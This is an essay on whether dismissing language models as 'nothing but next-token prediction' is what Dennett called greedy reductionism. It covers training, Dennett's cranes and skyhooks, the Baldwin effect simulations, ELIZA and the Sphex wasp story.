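# Is "nothing but next-token prediction" greedy reductionism? Dennett's test and the explanation of language model behaviour

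## What does "nothing but next-token prediction" say, and who says it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and produce text. People use them to answer questions, write software and work through mathematics problems. Many commentators respond to these abilities by saying that the model does "nothing but" next-token prediction, which means giving a probability to each token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word or character that the model processes as one unit. Other versions of the claim replace "next-token prediction" with "autocomplete", "gradient descent" or "matrix multiplication".

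In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the name "greedy reductionism" to the mistake of skipping whole levels of organisation in a hurry to tie everything to one simple process at the bottom. Whether it is greedy to call language models "nothing but next-token prediction" depends on what the speaker means, and speakers mean several different things. The choice also has consequences outside philosophy. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, observe that if these systems only predict tokens, it is hard to see how they could be dangerous, or how anyone could blame them for biased answers, whereas people expect more of an adviser or a trip planner.

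### How developers train and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens as input. Its output, as *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) stresses, is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a separate program then picks one. These probabilities are usually written P(next token | previous tokens), where the bar means "given". Nearly all current models use the transformer design, in which a mechanism called attention updates the numbers that represent each token with information from other tokens. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention allows the model to connect "it" with "class".

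The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, and run the model over it. At each position the model assigns its probabilities, and the training program looks up which token in fact came next. The error at that position, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token:

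loss = −ln P(actual next token | previous tokens)

Suppose the vocabulary holds only three tokens, and after "To be or not to" the model gives "be" a probability of 0.6, "have" 0.3 and "see" 0.1. The text continues with "be", so the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The loss would have been about 0.01 if the model had given "be" a probability of 0.99, and about 4.61 if it had made a confident mistake and given "be" only 0.01.

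For a longer text the losses add up. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out the standard definition, in which the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

P(x₁, …, x_K) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_K | x₁, …, x_{K−1})

If three successive tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the probability of the sequence is their product, 0.04. The three losses are 0.693, 0.223 and 2.303, and their sum, 3.219, is −ln 0.04. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make this sum as small as possible over the whole body of text.

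Gradient descent carries out the search. For every weight, it calculates which direction of change would lower the loss and moves the weight a small step that way. In the three-token example, the model first computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one, which gives −0.4 for "be", 0.3 for "have" and 0.1 for "see". A step of size 1 against the slope raises the score of "be" by 0.4 and lowers the others by 0.3 and 0.1. The probabilities become 0.741, 0.184 and 0.075, and the loss drops from 0.51 to 0.30. In a real model the scores cannot be changed directly, so the procedure passes the correction back through the network and adjusts weights that also serve every other context. The procedure determines only which changes reduce the error, and no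 developer specifies what calculation the weights should perform.

To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again, stopping when it picks a special token that marks the end. Always picking the most probable token is called "greedy decoding", which is unrelated to Dennett's use of "greedy". More often the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Dividing the model's raw scores by a setting called the temperature makes the probabilities less or more even. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "be" in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.78, and at 2 it falls to 0.47.

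Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text and is a poor assistant. The journalist Kelsey Piper tested the base version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, for *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, her early 2026 column in The Argument. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", the model continued mid-sentence, describing an invented president who resigned under fire and won a seat in Congress in 1887. When she asked for an answer in iambic pentameter, it produced a story about the letters of a Mrs Taylor.

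Post-training changes this, because developers train the base model further on prompts paired with good responses, and then on human rankings of its answers. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) also describes training on rewards that a program assigns by fixed rules, which is possible when an answer can be checked. Training on the paired responses still uses the next-token loss on different text, but training on rankings and rewards makes whole responses more probable when they score well, whether or not anyone ever wrote them.

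### Four claims under one slogan

With the procedure in view, the slogan comes apart into four claims.

- Training: developers trained the model to predict the next token.
- Output: the model produces its text one token at a time.
- Inner workings: predicting tokens is all that happens inside the model.
- Denial: the model therefore does not reason, plan or understand.

People on both sides of the debate agree that language models are trained to predict the next token, but not that they are trained only to do that. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes one of the people who wrote the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", who explains that "parroting" describes how models learn, by following a text piece by piece with a reward for each correct prediction. Hussain and colleagues write that it is now often false to say that developers train a model only to predict tokens,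 though they grant that pretraining still took the vast majority of data and computing power as of 2025.

A reader who commented on Piper's column made the claim about output this way: "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors." On this view, post-training and hidden prompts shift the probabilities, but almost all the information is in the base model. Shanahan (2022) had made a similar claim in a footnote to *Talking About Large Language Models*, that a fine-tuned model is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language, though a slightly perturbed one.

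Piper holds the opposite, that nearly all the intelligent behaviour comes from the stages after pretraining. The GPT-2 demonstration does not support so strong a claim. The model is tiny, as Piper concedes, so its failures reflect its size as well as the missing post-training. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, cited evidence that models acquire most of their capabilities in pretraining. Shanahan also describes how to get answers from a base model without further training. If the question is placed at the end of an invented dialogue between a user and a knowledgeable assistant, the likely continuation is an answer.

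The commenter is right that the system still emits tokens by probability after every stage, but the meaning of "predict" changes. In pretraining, there is a real next token to get right. No such token exists when a post-trained model answers a new question, and its probabilities work as a rule for choosing what to write. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) adds that next-token prediction can implement a policy over actions when the model is connected to tools and the results are fed back in. It accepts "next-token predictor" as an accurate description of the mechanism but rejects it as a complete account of the system.

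The best-known statement about inner workings is in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how those forms combine and "without any reference to meaning". They argued that readers find the result coherent because people interpret language by imagining a speaker with beliefs and intentions, even when there is none. In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper brought a version of this claim to a wide audience in *The Atlantic*, arguing that language models write without thinking, by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another".

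Shanahan's position is often grouped with these, but it is more careful. He advises readers to keep reminding themselves how the system works before they describe it with words like "knows" or "believes". A model might complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned with "the Shire". To a reader these are a fact about the world, a line of verse and a fact about a novel, but the model performs the same operation each time, and a user who forgets this may trust the wrong answer. Shanahan does write of the bare model that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction", and he denies that it has beliefs. But he also says he is not arguing that a system built on a language model could never merit such words. In a 2024 version, which Grzankowski and colleagues quote,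 he calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" and finds it noteworthy that this suffices for solving reasoning problems the model has not seen before, which is close to the reverse of the denial.

Defenders of the denial have kept writing as the models improved. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) contends that the standard definitions of reasoning do not fit a transformer's computations, so the label "reasoning model" borrows prestige from philosophy and psychology. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) calls the models engines of "stochastic inference". It argues that they capture which tokens follow which but do not evaluate truth, and that the need for another system to check their statements against reality confirms this. On this account, stored knowledge and pattern completion can together produce text that closely resembles deliberate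 reasoning. This is a strong form of the denial because it accepts that the outputs are good and explains why.

### Why training and output leave the inner workings open

Treating the four claims as a single argument, each following from the one before, produces what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy": because developers pretrain a model to reduce prediction error, all it does is predict tokens, and so it cannot reason. They object that this argument ignores post-training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. The second mistake matters more, because it would remain even if post-training did not exist.

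The product formula, which splits the probability of a text into one factor per token, holds for any distribution over texts, whatever produced them. It applies to a novelist's drafts, a mathematician's proofs and the output of a random word generator. We therefore can't infer anything about how a system arrives at its probabilities from knowing that its text comes out according to P(next token | previous tokens). The probabilities could come from a table of counts, or from a procedure that works out a sum and then writes down the digits.

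People can predict the next symbol too. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a study of how predictable printed English is, and The Hedgehog Review (2023) describes the guessing game behind it. Shannon picks a passage at random and asks a player, Mary, to guess it one letter at a time, counting the space as a letter. When she misses, he tells her the right answer. She guesses "The" correctly, misses the first letters of "room", then gets the rest of that word and "was" without an error. By the end she has guessed 89 of 129 characters correctly. Mary's task is to predict the next symbol, and she gives one symbol at a time, but she does it by knowing English and having some idea of what happens in rooms. She learned English long before the game, so her case is relevant to output but not to training.

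Hussain and colleagues make a deliberately silly comparison between training and natural selection. Natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, so humans are "just next-child producers", yet nobody concludes that humans cannot think. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay, makes the same comparison using a person doing arithmetic. The process that built the brain rewarded reproduction, but the person carries the one without any reference to reproduction. A simple standard of success can select a complicated mechanism if that mechanism scores better.

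Hussain and colleagues name some limits of the comparison with evolution. The environment in which humans evolved may have been richer than a body of online text, and organisms competed for resources. Perhaps thought requires those features, but that would be a substantive theory about which training conditions yield which abilities, and someone would have to defend it. The comparison shows only that a simple objective doesn't imply a simple mechanism. It gives no reason to think that language models do have rich inner workings.

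The claim that token prediction is "all that happens inside" a language model is trivial if it means only that every internal step contributes to the output probabilities. A substantive version has to describe how the model produces those probabilities. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, and later argues against, a version in which the model matches statistical patterns from extensive word-counting. The model would then approximate "Blockhead", Ned Block's imaginary machine of 1981 that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Taken literally, this is false of current models. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models produce text absent from their training data and that their capacity to memorise is bounded. A looser version, in which models rely on shallow patterns and fail on unfamiliar tasks, is a serious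 hypothesis. Only experiments on trained models can support or refute it, because the training objective is the same whether or not it is true.

The last step, from prediction to the denial of reasoning, also needs the premise that predicting and reasoning exclude each other. According to an influential family of theories in neuroscience, the brain learns by predicting its own sensory input. If these theories are even partly right, a rule that predictors do not think would imply that people do not think either.

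The denial could still be true, and its better defenders support it with a further premise, which they argue for. Bender and colleagues argue that training text contains only the form of language and gives no access to meaning. Shanahan argues that a bare model has no external reality to check its words against. Complexity theorists can supply a different kind of premise by proving that a transformer, under given constraints, cannot solve certain computational problems. But these proofs cover only particular problems, not anything as broad as "reasoning".

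Such premises have the merit of being testable. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* notes that Bender and Alexander Koller claimed in an earlier paper that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Models now do so routinely. The wider thesis about meaning may still hold without that example, but its supporters have to explain how.

### "Justaism" and "nothing-buttery"

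In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the text of a talk that he posted in February 2024, Aaronson mocked the habit of treating the slogan as self-evident, calling it "the religion of Justaism": GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, "justa" function approximator, "justa" gigantic autocomplete, "justa" stochastic parrot. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist and was working at OpenAI at the time. When a reader insisted that GPT only seems to interpret and learn, he replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilisation. He complains that people slide from the philosophical question of whether machines truly think to the empirical question of what machines will be able to do.

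Hussain and colleagues gave the joke a more exact meaning, using "Justaism" for dismissing a model as "just" some simple thing without stating which capacity it lacks or showing that it lacks it. They separate an objection to simple objectives ("it's just a next-token predictor") from an objection to machines as such ("it's just a machine"), and mention a possible third, that models merely reproduce what they have memorised. They exempt critics who name the missing capacity, such as Bender and Koller in their argument about form and meaning. The phrase "stochastic parrot" can therefore be Justaism or shorthand for a real argument, depending on who uses it. Hussain and colleagues don't claim that models have cognition, but they conclude that the training objective alone cannot settle whether they do.

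Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*. They call any argument that starts from low-level computational details a "Just an X" fallacy, and maintain that sophisticated models are full cognitive agents with beliefs and desires. One can reject the fallacy without accepting that view. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) criticises debunking arguments without adopting it. The paper examines two strategies for debunking claims that language models have minds, one of which appeals to how the models came about, and finds that both tend to assume what they set out to prove.

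Grzankowski and colleagues ask why the reduction stops at token prediction. One could go further and say that a language model only multiplies numbers. Hardly anyone does, and they think this is because developers optimised the calculations for a task about tokens. But developers also optimise the model for answering questions and giving advice, so the same reasoning supports describing it as doing those things too. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started improving it as a toy. WD-40, on their account, remains a water displacer even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never redesigned it for that use.

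They also point out that a low-level description leaves some differences between models unexplained. Suppose one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Token prediction cannot explain why the baseball model is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg, because both models predict tokens. A defender can fairly reply that the training data explains the difference, but then the explanation is no longer "nothing but next-token prediction", because it includes what the text was about and what the model learned from it.

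The complaint is much older than language models. In 1935 a reviewer in the philosophy journal *Mind* praised a book by Carl Jung as the antithesis of "'nothing-but'-ism". "Nothing-buttery" entered American English in the early 1950s. In *The Human Brain* (1955), John Pfeiffer noted that people called the brain nothing but a machine, usually in a tone meant to end the discussion, and that one investigator called this "nothing buttery" thinking. Pfeiffer thought it an insult to the brain "and to the machines". The word reached Britain around 1960 and peaked in popularity around 1970. In that decade Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist, made it widely known and debated in public with B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who held that behaviour needs no explanation in terms of mental states. Dennett later chose Skinner as a model case of the greedy reductionist.

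## What did Dennett mean by greedy reductionism, cranes and skyhooks?

Dennett (1995) coined the term "greedy reductionism" in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* while defending reductionism. In the third chapter, he argues that mindless processes produced every eye, wing and brain, and that no miracle is needed to explain them. He wanted to separate this position from a cruder one that resembles it.

### Design without a designer

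On Dennett's account, people before Darwin ranked everything in a pyramid, with God at the top, followed by Mind, Design, Order, Chaos and Nothing. Order is regularity, and design is regularity that serves a purpose. The solar system is highly ordered but isn't for anything, whereas an eye is for seeing. In the old picture, design had to come from a mind above it. Darwin reversed this: given order and enough time, natural selection produces design, and minds are among its late products.

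Design in this sense takes work. Dennett accepts the starting point of the theologian William Paley, who argued that a watch found on a heath needs an explanation, because a lot of research and development goes into a watch. Paley inferred an intelligent maker. Darwin found a process that could do the same work over a very long time by conserving each improvement, so that later generations did not have to start again. The older principle, that only an intelligence can make an intelligence, doesn't explain who made the first one.

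Dennett treats the amount of design in a thing as a measure of the work behind it. Finding a clam-rake on an empty beach on another planet would be more exciting than finding a clam, because the planet would first have had to produce a maker of clam-rakes. He admits that nobody has a general way to measure design, and relies instead on intuitions, such as that a shark contains more design than an amoeba. This is a weak spot, because without such a measure it is hard to check whether something speeds up design.

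### Skyhooks and cranes

The *Oxford English Dictionary* traces "skyhook" to 1915, when a pilot ordered to stay aloft for another hour replied that his machine had no skyhooks. Dennett uses the word for a "mind-first" force, power or process, an exception to the principle that all design ultimately results from mindless mechanism. Any source of design or intelligence, divine or not, is a skyhook if no simpler process produced it.

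A crane lifts too, but it stands on the ground. Dennett defines it as a subprocess or special feature of a design process that meets two conditions:

- It speeds up, locally, the slow basic process of natural selection.
- It is itself a product of that basic process, and one that people could have predicted or can explain in retrospect.

Dennett requires a demonstration that a crane speeds up design and that it is itself a product of natural selection. Thick fur is a product of natural selection, but if it doesn't speed up later design, it is an ordinary adaptation, not a crane. A guardian angel who steered useful mutations towards the right animals would speed up design, but it wouldn't be a crane because natural selection didn't produce it. A small crane can also help build a larger one, with no limit in principle to how far this can continue.

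Sex is Dennett's first example of a crane. Sexual species can evolve improvements much faster than asexual ones, but this cannot be why sex arose, since evolution has no foresight and sex has a large immediate disadvantage in that each parent passes on only half its genes to each offspring. Some short-term benefit must have sustained it, and biologists disagree about which. A crane can therefore arise for reasons unrelated to its power as a crane.

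Genetic engineering was developed for that power, so whether it counts as a crane depends mainly on its origin. It is a crane if genetic engineers are wholly products of earlier evolution. If their minds could do creative things that no algorithmic process could do, the same technique would depend on a skyhook. We can't tell a crane from a skyhook by watching what it does, because the difference lies in its history.

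### The Baldwin effect in numbers

Dennett's third example began as a search for a skyhook. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who worried that Darwin had left the mind too small a role, asked whether animals that solve problems during their lives could guide the evolution of their species. He concluded that they could, even without passing on anything they had learned. If animals vary in how close their inborn wiring comes to a useful trick, those that start closer will learn it sooner and leave more offspring. Over generations, more of what the animals once had to learn becomes inborn.

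Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, built a deliberately extreme simulation of this. Each organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. A gene has three possible forms: 1 puts the connection in, 0 leaves it out, and ? lets the organism switch it on or off. Only one wiring of the whole network is useful, and we can take it to be the one with all 20 connections in place. A network with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none.

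Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the settings. The population has 1,000 organisms, and in the first generation each gene is 1 with probability 0.25, 0 with probability 0.25 and ? with probability 0.5. Every organism then gets up to 1,000 learning trials, in each of which it sets all its switches at random. If it hits on the good network, it stops and keeps it. When that happens after i trials, its fitness, which governs its chance of becoming a parent, is

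F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i) / 1000

An organism born with twenty 1s needs no trials and scores 20, while one with a single 0 can never succeed and scores 1. Offspring combine the genes of two parents and inherit the question marks as question marks, whatever their parents learned.

Without learning, the search is likely to fail. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible genomes of 0s and 1s, and fifty generations of 1,000 organisms sample at most 50,000 of them. Every wrong genome scores the same, so nothing guides the search towards the right one. Hinton and Nowlan compare it to looking for a needle in a haystack.

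The question marks change what selection can act on. Consider organisms that have no 0s. With k question marks, each trial succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, and the fitness rule then gives these averages:

| Question marks (all other genes are 1) | Chance of success within 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 9 | 86% | 11.6 |
| 5 | practically certain | 19.4 |
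| 0 | no trials needed | 20 |

Replacing one question mark with a 1 now raises average fitness, most of all in the middle of the range, where going from ten question marks to nine raises it from 7.9 to 11.6. Fitness therefore rises gradually towards the peak. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, recounts that the 0s disappeared within about 20 generations. After 50 generations, about 55% of genes were 1s and 45% were question marks. Turney reports that a typical organism then had nine question marks and an expected fitness of about 11.6, compared with about 1 for a population that could not learn. The remaining question marks fade slowly because an organism with only a few of them learns the rest almost at once. Turney also describes a 500-generation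 run by Harvey in which they never quite disappeared. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) adds that most follow-up work tracked how common each gene form was, although Baldwin's idea concerns whether the learned trait becomes fixed in the genes.

Houghton got a similar result without learning. He put organisms into groups of four and rewarded a group if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member had the right gene. The average number of right genes rose quickly from six to 16, then slowly towards 20. Cooperation, like learning, gives value to an incomplete set of genes. Neither helps a trait such as an eye evolve if five per cent of an eye is useless.

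The original simulation does not fully meet Dennett's two conditions, because it takes the origin of learning for granted. The programmers put in the question marks and the ability to recognise the good network, which Hinton and Nowlan say in a footnote must come before the Baldwin effect. The model therefore shows how learning would help evolution once it existed, but a separate argument is needed to show that natural selection produced learning.

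Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They attributed this to mating, which they said would break up a correct genome before it could spread. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, found a mistake in that explanation. When a correct genome mates with a random one, the child has about a 1 in 19 chance of being correct. Since a correct organism is 20 times as fit as the others, it can expect slightly more than one correct child, and about two in large populations. The correct genome therefore spreads rapidly once it appears. In 14 of 100 runs with 1,000 organisms that could not learn, it took over the population within 150 generations. With 100,000 such organisms, it took over in 28 generations on average, about as long as the learners needed.

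Learning still helps at the original settings, where 14 successes in 100 is a poor record. But Santos and colleagues show that the advantage depends on those settings. With 30 genes and the same 1,000 trials, even learners would need more than 1,000 generations. They also say that the effect still lacks convincing evidence from nature, and they criticise Dennett by name for relying on it. Dennett (2003), in *The Baldwin Effect*, recalled that he had thought the matter was no longer controversial. The dispute weakens his example more than his definition, because people could be wrong about whether learning speeds up evolution and then correct the error with algebra and a computer, at least in a model.

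### Good and greedy reductionists

People who dislike Darwinian explanations often call them reductionist. Dennett replies that the word has a bland meaning and a preposterous one. In the bland sense, a reductionist holds that Supreme Court justices obey the law of gravity just as an avalanche does, which no sane scientist disputes. In the preposterous sense, which probably describes nobody, a reductionist wants to throw out the vocabulary of the higher-level sciences and write a comparison of Keats and Shelley from the molecular point of view.

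Dennett distinguishes good reductionists, who think they can explain everything without skyhooks, from greedy ones, who think they can explain everything without cranes. He also describes greed as skipping levels, which overlaps with this distinction but is not the same. Cranes concern how something came to be, while levels also concern how it works now. For example, explaining a Supreme Court decision in terms of molecules skips a level, whether or not courts have ever acted as cranes by speeding up the design of something.

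Skipping levels of explanation doesn't by itself make a reduction greedy. Dennett says we should condemn overzealous reduction only when it falsifies the phenomena. An astronomer who treats a planet as a single point leaves out its geology and weather but still gets the orbit right. The mistake is to treat the short account as the whole one. In *What I'm reading*, the economist John Quiggin (2003) caricatures this mistake. His greedy reductionist begins with the trivial truth that Australia's High Court is a result of evolutionary events on the African savanna, then slides to a claim about the best way to explain the court.

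### Skinner and Searle

Dennett's prime example of a greedy reductionist is B. F. Skinner, whom he had already attacked in an earlier essay. His scheme of four kinds of creature, each a subset of the one before, shows what he thinks Skinner left out. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and natural selection weeds out the bad designs. Skinnerian creatures try out actions blindly and repeat whatever brought a reward, which psychologists call operant conditioning. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test actions against inner information about the world, so they can reject a bad idea before it kills them. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also import tools for thinking from their culture, above all words.

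Dennett counts conditioning as a crane, since it is the kind of learning that drives the Baldwin effect. He thinks Skinner's mistake was to credit this one process with all learning and all mentality, in people as well as pigeons. An experimenter can look for what Skinner's account omits, because a Popperian animal can avoid a first mistake that a purely Skinnerian one must make in the world. Dennett notes that Skinner's followers never managed to show that even pigeons were merely Skinnerian.

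Skinner does not quite fit the official definition, because he did use a crane. In a review carried by Douban, Danny Yee writes that the most common reductionists do use cranes, but restrict the kinds they allow or put too much weight on one of them, usually genetics or physics. That describes Skinner better than Dennett's slogan does. Skinner also considered himself an opponent of reductionism. He accepted that inner states exist and denied only that anyone needs them to explain behaviour.

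Dennett's example of the opposite error is the philosopher John Searle. Searle held that words on a page have only derived meaning, borrowed from the people who use them, whereas human thoughts have "original intentionality", which means they are about things in their own right. Dennett compares the mind to the coin detector in a vending machine. In the United States, a certain state of the detector means that a quarter has gone in. If someone moves the machine to Panama and keeps it there because a Panamanian coin also triggers it, the same state comes to mean that the Panamanian coin has gone in. The state's meaning depends on the job someone chose the detector to do. Dennett thinks that natural selection gave brains their jobs in a similar way, and that human meaning grew by degrees from such simple beginnings. He considers anyone who insists on a kind of meaning that could not have grown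 this way to be believing in skyhooks.

Searle would have rejected the label. He accepted evolution and said that brains produce intentionality by ordinary biological causes, as stomachs produce digestion. He did not explain which causes do this or how they arose. But a cause can be unexplained without being miraculous, so the charge holds only if his idea of original meaning rules out any gradual origin. Dennett thinks it does, because Searle denied that natural selection gives anything a real function.

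### What biologists and philosophers objected to

Dennett's book attacks the work of the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould at length, and Gould called it an "ultra-Darwinian manifesto". Gould (1997), in *Evolution: The Pleasures of Pluralism*, extended the criticism to evolutionary psychology, though he agreed that psychologists have much to learn from evolutionary biology. He thought that chance, structural constraint and by-products matter in evolution alongside natural selection. In Edge's *The Pattern of Life's History*, Dennett replies that his view is reductionist only in saying that there are no miracles.

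That answer misses part of Gould's point, since Gould was not asking for miracles. A random change in gene frequencies is mindless, so it is not a skyhook, and it need not speed up design, so it is not a crane either. The geneticist H. Allen Orr complained that the book ignored the neutral theory, which holds that most evolution at the molecular level comes from such random drift. Dennett (1996) replied in *One Fan's Pratfalls* that he was explaining design and that the neutral theory does not explain it. This is fair, but it means the distinction between cranes and skyhooks applies only to explanations of design, so someone who doubts that a given trait is a design at all is not looking for a skyhook.

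Orr's other objection was to the claim that natural selection is "substrate-neutral", meaning that it works in any material as long as the steps are the same. Dennett needs this claim to apply natural selection to culture. Orr pointed out that evolution would stop if the traits of two parents blended like paints, because useful variations would be diluted. He took this to show that the material matters. Dennett answered that the problem lies in the rules of inheritance, not the material that carries them, since Gregor Mendel and Ronald Fisher worked out the right rules without knowing that genes are made of DNA. Dennett has the better argument here. But if evolution depends on the rules, someone has to show that culture follows suitable ones, and Orr doubted that anybody knew enough about how people hold ideas in their heads. Dennett conceded that a predictive science of cultural evolution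 might be impossible. The cranes he finds in culture therefore haven't been fully demonstrated, as his own definition requires.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued against natural selection itself in the London Review of Books essay *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*. Polar bears are white, and they also match their surroundings. In the Arctic the two traits go together, so the same bears survive whichever trait is being selected for. A breeder could aim at one and not the other, but natural selection has no aims, and Fodor concluded that there is no fact about which trait it selected for. If he were right, Dennett would lose the idea of design as order that serves a purpose, and cranes would have nothing to speed up. The natural reply is that a white bear on brown ground would gain nothing from being white, so bears were selected for matching their surroundings. That seems adequate where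 somebody can test the traits separately, but it leaves real doubt about traits whose original environment has gone. Dennett also rejected Fodor's argument.

### Does "greedy" name a definite error?

Dennett complains that "reductionism" has become a term of abuse with no fixed meaning, and the same could happen to "greedy". His definitions guard against this somewhat. To justify the charge, a critic has to name the crane or level that an explanation leaves out, show that the basic process produced it, and say what the explanation gets wrong as a result. Saying only that the explanation feels too simple is not enough. The charge against Skinner comes close to this standard, because it names a missing ability (testing actions before performing them) and a difference in behaviour that would follow.

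The hardest case is Dennett's own theory of consciousness. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he argued that consciousness arises from the coordinated activity of many parts of the brain, none of which is conscious. Critics said that he had explained consciousness away. Thomas Nagel renewed the objection in the New York Review of Books, in response to Dennett's later work, which describes the everyday picture of the mind as a "user-illusion", comparable to the icons on a computer screen. Nagel argued that a theory of consciousness has to explain how things seem to a person, and that calling this an illusion leaves it unexplained.

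Dennett had already answered that a proper reduction keeps minds, purposes and meanings, but "demystified" and on firmer foundations. He thought he had removed a mistaken description of consciousness and kept consciousness itself. He is certainly not greedy in the sense of doing without cranes, because his account of the mind has many levels of them. But his other criterion, that an explanation must not falsify the phenomena, doesn't settle the dispute, because he and Nagel disagree about what the phenomenon is. They would first have to agree on a description of consciousness that didn't already favour one of them.

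## When does a mechanical explanation replace a description in terms of meaning or belief?

Explaining something away means explaining it in a way that shows a richer description of it to be false or unnecessary. Nagel thought Dennett had done this to consciousness, and the two could not agree on what needed explaining. In easier cases, everyone can see what the richer description claims and how a mechanism undermines it.

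### A program and a wasp

In the early 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he built it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, though people remember it as the first chatbot. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. In Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, the user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come to the session. Much later ELIZA asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father, and she types only "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come to the session.

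The reply reads like an insight. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how the program produced such replies. It checks each word of the user's sentence against a list of keywords and chooses the match with the highest rank. It then tries that keyword's templates. One template looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", so it cuts "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule prints "What makes you think I", the third piece and "you", which gives "What makes you think I hate you". If the sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA makes an empty remark or brings back something it had made from an earlier sentence, as it did when it mentioned the boyfriend after "Bullies".

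Weizenbaum began his paper with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". Once an observer has seen the procedures, he wrote, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. He wanted his readers to do this with ELIZA. The explanation succeeds because it correctly predicts behaviour that the richer description does not. A rule that turns "I am X" into "How long have you been X" would answer "I am Tuesday" with "How long have you been Tuesday", a reply that nobody who understood the sentence would give.

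Weizenbaum also explained why ELIZA seemed to understand its users. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users make the same assumption, and so credit it with knowledge and insight it lacks. ELIZA's rules explain its replies, and the users' assumptions explain why those replies seem to show understanding, so there is no need to suppose that ELIZA understands anything.

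Philosophers' favourite example from nature is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect the burrow, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. One experimenter did this forty times, with the same result each time. The inspection looks prudent, but it seems to be part of a fixed routine that she restarts whenever she has to bring the cricket back. Dennett used the story for some thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks clever.

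The story is exaggerated. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also tested a colony some distance away, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Around 1900, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham found that their wasp stopped making the extra visit after four to seven repetitions. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his source mentioned it in the same paragraph as Fabre's. In the largest study that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five stopped looking for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons.

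The repeated visit may also have a purpose. Some wasps use it to turn round inside the burrow, and Brockmann thought it was almost certainly a response to prey that can get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Other parts of the wasps' behaviour are quite flexible. Wasps of a related genus tend several nests at once, inspect each one, remember how much food it holds and bring the right amount later.

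A wasp that really did repeat her routine for ever would still be a good example of unmasking. But Keijzer's history should make us suspicious of such neat stories, because for decades people accepted a simple mechanism that much of the evidence contradicted. Even a correct explanation of one routine would not have explained the wasp's memory for her nests.

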